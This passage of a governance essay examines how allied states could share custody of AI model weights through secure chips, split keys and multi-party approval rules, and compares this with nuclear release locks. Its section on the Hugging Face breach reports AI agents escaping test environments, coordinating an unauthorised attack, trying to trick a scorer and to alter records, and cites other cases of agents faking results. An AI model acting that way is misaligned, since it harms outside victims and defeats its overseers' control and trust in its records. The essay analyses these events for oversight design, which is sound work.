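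D also has the machines in its own building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, warns that trusted execution environments protect against hostile software but are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access. This weakness matters far more when the suspected party is a state with its own laboratories than when a bank rents a server from a cloud company.

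Partners would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia and Intel, whose products researchers have used in recent tests, are both American, and a partner might fear that the US government could make the companies sign false measurements. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that commercial designs would satisfy states that distrust each other. They cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. As one remedy, they suggest passing everything through two security chips, each designed and made by a different bloc, and locking the device if the outputs differ. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's box inside the other's.

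*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an AI chip and a small supervising processor share a sealed case. If anyone tampered with the case, it would wipe the secrets held by both the chip and the processor, and could permanently disable the chip. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a group of states could share certification bodies and recognize each other's attestations, so a small partner would not need its own chip laboratory.

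The parts of such a lock differ widely in maturity:

| Part | State in 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Secret sharing | Well established |
| Trusted execution and attestation on AI chips | On sale, for commercial threats |
| Tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips that rival states would trust | Proposed |
| Protection of weights against the strongest states | Possibly many years away |

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The survey reports a slowdown of under 7% when a small version of Meta's Llama model answers requests, and almost none for a larger one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that the field has only recently moved from discussing designs to measuring performance. Its tests used two modest models on a single chip.

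Experts still treat much of the security as work to be done. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what the field should build. Protecting weights with confidential computing, the general name for these techniques, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from such projects, but this gives them little reason to understate how much already exists.

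### Custody in several states

Forethought's proposal for an AGI company includes the most specific plan for shared custody. If the technology allows, each of the nine founding members would hold part of the key needed to decrypt the model weights, and two thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to use it. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI is built. The notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* name Shamir's secret sharing as one way to split the key.

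If each founder held one share, the United States would have a majority of the company's votes but only a ninth of the key. Six allies could open the weights without it, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Shamir's scheme can prevent this because it lets a party hold several shares. Suppose the United States had four shares, each of the eight allies had one, and opening the weights took nine. The allies would have only eight between them, so they would need the United States. The United States would need five allies, so any four could block it from opening the weights.

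Forethought concedes in a note that the United States might not accept its proposal to give every founder's leaders shutdown switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. This threat is credible only if the founder is willing to lose its investment, and destroying chips in Japan would not erase a copy of the weights in Virginia.

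Forethought's plan to put half the computing power outside the United States would also leave more places to guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a few physical locations, because inspectors would need to monitor every place where the model runs. It adds that security against the most capable states could take many years to develop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by such states without government help. Two or three jointly guarded sites in different countries might be a reasonable compromise. Belfield points out that partners may want several sites anyway, since a nearby data centre can answer their requests faster.

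### How many partners should have to agree

Every additional approval that a lock requires makes misuse harder and legitimate use slower. Suppose that five partners consider each request separately. Each approves a proper request in time with probability 0.9, and wrongly approves an improper one with probability 0.2. If three approvals are enough, the chance that a proper request passes is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five partners approve it:

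10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four partners approve. Doing the same for other thresholds, and for improper requests, gives:

| Approvals required | Proper requests that pass | Improper requests that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | over 99.9% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
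| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity blocks almost every improper request, but also about two in five proper ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If partners receive ten proper requests for every improper one, moving from three approvals to four is worthwhile if one improper use does more than about 14 times as much harm as blocking a proper one. Moving from four to five is worthwhile only if it does more than 500 times as much. Unanimity might therefore make sense for an attack that could start a war, but not for repairing a hospital's software.

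The number of approvals required should therefore depend on the action. Partners could let the operator defend their networks with two approvals, or none, but require four for an attack on someone else's. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft of very strict rules for protecting advanced models, calls for at least two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights. It also repeats a warning from NIST, the American standards body, about requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response.

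The figures in the table hold only if the partners judge independently, which allies rarely do. They share intelligence, talk to each other before voting and often follow the strongest member. Suppose that one improper request in ten comes with a false intelligence report that convinces all five partners, that they judge the rest separately, and that each still approves 20% of improper requests overall. A three-of-five rule then passes 11% of improper requests. A five-of-five rule passes 10%, about 300 times the rate under independent judgment. Requiring two more governments to agree adds almost no protection, because all five believe the same report.

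Agreement among allies also has an advantage, because if they tend to approve the same proper requests, requiring unanimity blocks fewer of those than the table suggests. If all five always decided alike, every threshold would pass 90% of proper requests and 20% of improper ones, the same as a single partner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that extra checks help when they fail for different reasons, and help little when they share data, a model or a mistaken assumption. A partner with its own intelligence service is therefore a better check than several that depend on the operator's, and so is a partner that does not use the operator's AI model to assess the operator's request.

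Approvers also need to know what they are approving. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a similar lock that would let large training runs start only after several parties had signed. It notes that the parties would need details that might be sensitive, and that everyone with a veto would gain enormous power over new technology. For a cyber attack, D would have to tell C the target and perhaps the flaw it meant to use. If that information leaked, the enemy could repair the flaw.

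### Copies, uses and speed

A release lock suits a warhead better than it suits a model. A thief who steals a bomb gets only one, its guards will notice that it is missing, and the lock has to hold only until the owner recovers or destroys it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. The lock on a model also has to hold for every copy, because one unencrypted copy defeats it permanently.

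Nuclear use is also easier to recognise than AI use. A nuclear explosion is obvious, and an inspector can measure how far a centrifuge plant has enriched its uranium. An AI model can answer questions, write code and search for flaws, and the same search can serve a repair or an attack. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control requires separate authorisation for each use because people so often put AI systems to new purposes. This would be unworkable if every request counted as a use. NATO's communications agency has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which would be 30 million requests at 10,000 tokens each, or more than eleven every second.

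Partners could consent only to categories of use, and in practice a classifier running on the operator's machines would assign each request to a category. The partners would then have influence mainly by helping to write and test the classifier's rules, and by checking that the operator still used the version they approved. Attestation works well for this check, but even the approved classifier could miss an attack that a user split into innocent-looking requests.

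Some decisions will also have to be made before governments can discuss them. If an attacker's software changes its method every few minutes, a defender cannot wait for five governments to respond. The partners can agree on limits in advance, as NATO's governments did late in the Kosovo war when they set a threshold for civilian casualties. But such limits work only if the operator's system stays within them, and in July 2026 one operator's system exceeded its limits.

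### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had put them in separate closed environments. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

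METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026). One agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. The most common aim in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An unreleased model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

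OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's. By the company's account, it learned that its agents had probably carried out the attack only on 20 July, four days after the victim, Hugging Face, had disclosed the breach.

The investigation covered almost only the week of 7–13 July, and its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how much damage the agents did. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR took no payment and says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

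Shared consent to starting the model would probably not have prevented this. Five governments asked to approve a test of cyber skills in a closed environment would have had good reason to agree. They would have needed a way to notice that the agents had left the environment, and a quick way to stop them. Records of use would help, but some of the agents tried to alter records of what they had done, though the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original source of the transcripts that week. Partners should therefore receive their own copy of these records as the model runs, on machines that neither the operator nor the model can change.

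The agents were being tested, so the breach does not show how often a model would escape its limits in ordinary use. But it was not the only such incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases involving major developers' agents. In some, the agents made up results, and in others they escaped from a test or did something their users had not wanted. The nuclear arrangements had to guard against thieves, disloyal crews and hasty presidents, but not against a weapon that might find a target by itself.

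### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

These differences lead some specialists to reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three objections. First, AI has uses across the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Second, AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that a few states can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

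They would rather build on bodies that set standards for aviation, medicines and telecommunications, and they predicted that commercial incentives would push companies to spread their models widely. The advice suits most uses of AI, but it suits the strongest cyber models less well, because in 2026 their developers withheld the weights and governments without access had to ask for it. The prediction has held for hosted access, but not for the weights of those models.

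Their third objection is the most relevant to partners. If AI's value is continuous, a partner that loses the best model can fall back on a slightly worse one, while a state that gives up its only bomb has none. The fallback makes it easier for the partner to refuse a bad agreement. It helps less when a small gap in performance decides whether an attack succeeds, as mid-2026 tests of cyber models suggested it could.

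Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology and defends the comparison. She accepts that the technologies differ a great deal, but finds that many writers use the comparison to borrow concepts, identify mistakes to avoid, or show from old proposals that governments have considered radical ideas before, rather than to copy nuclear policy. Discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

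One of the failures she discusses is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could similarly reject a plan that gives the United States 52% of the votes in the only company allowed to build AGI, even if every founding member held a share of the key.

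Hatz also cites Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation over nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining how a safety device worked could expose secrets about the weapon. A release lock for AI has the same problem. Before relying on it, partners would have to examine the program, the chips and the building, and what they learned could help them, or a spy among them, steal the weights.
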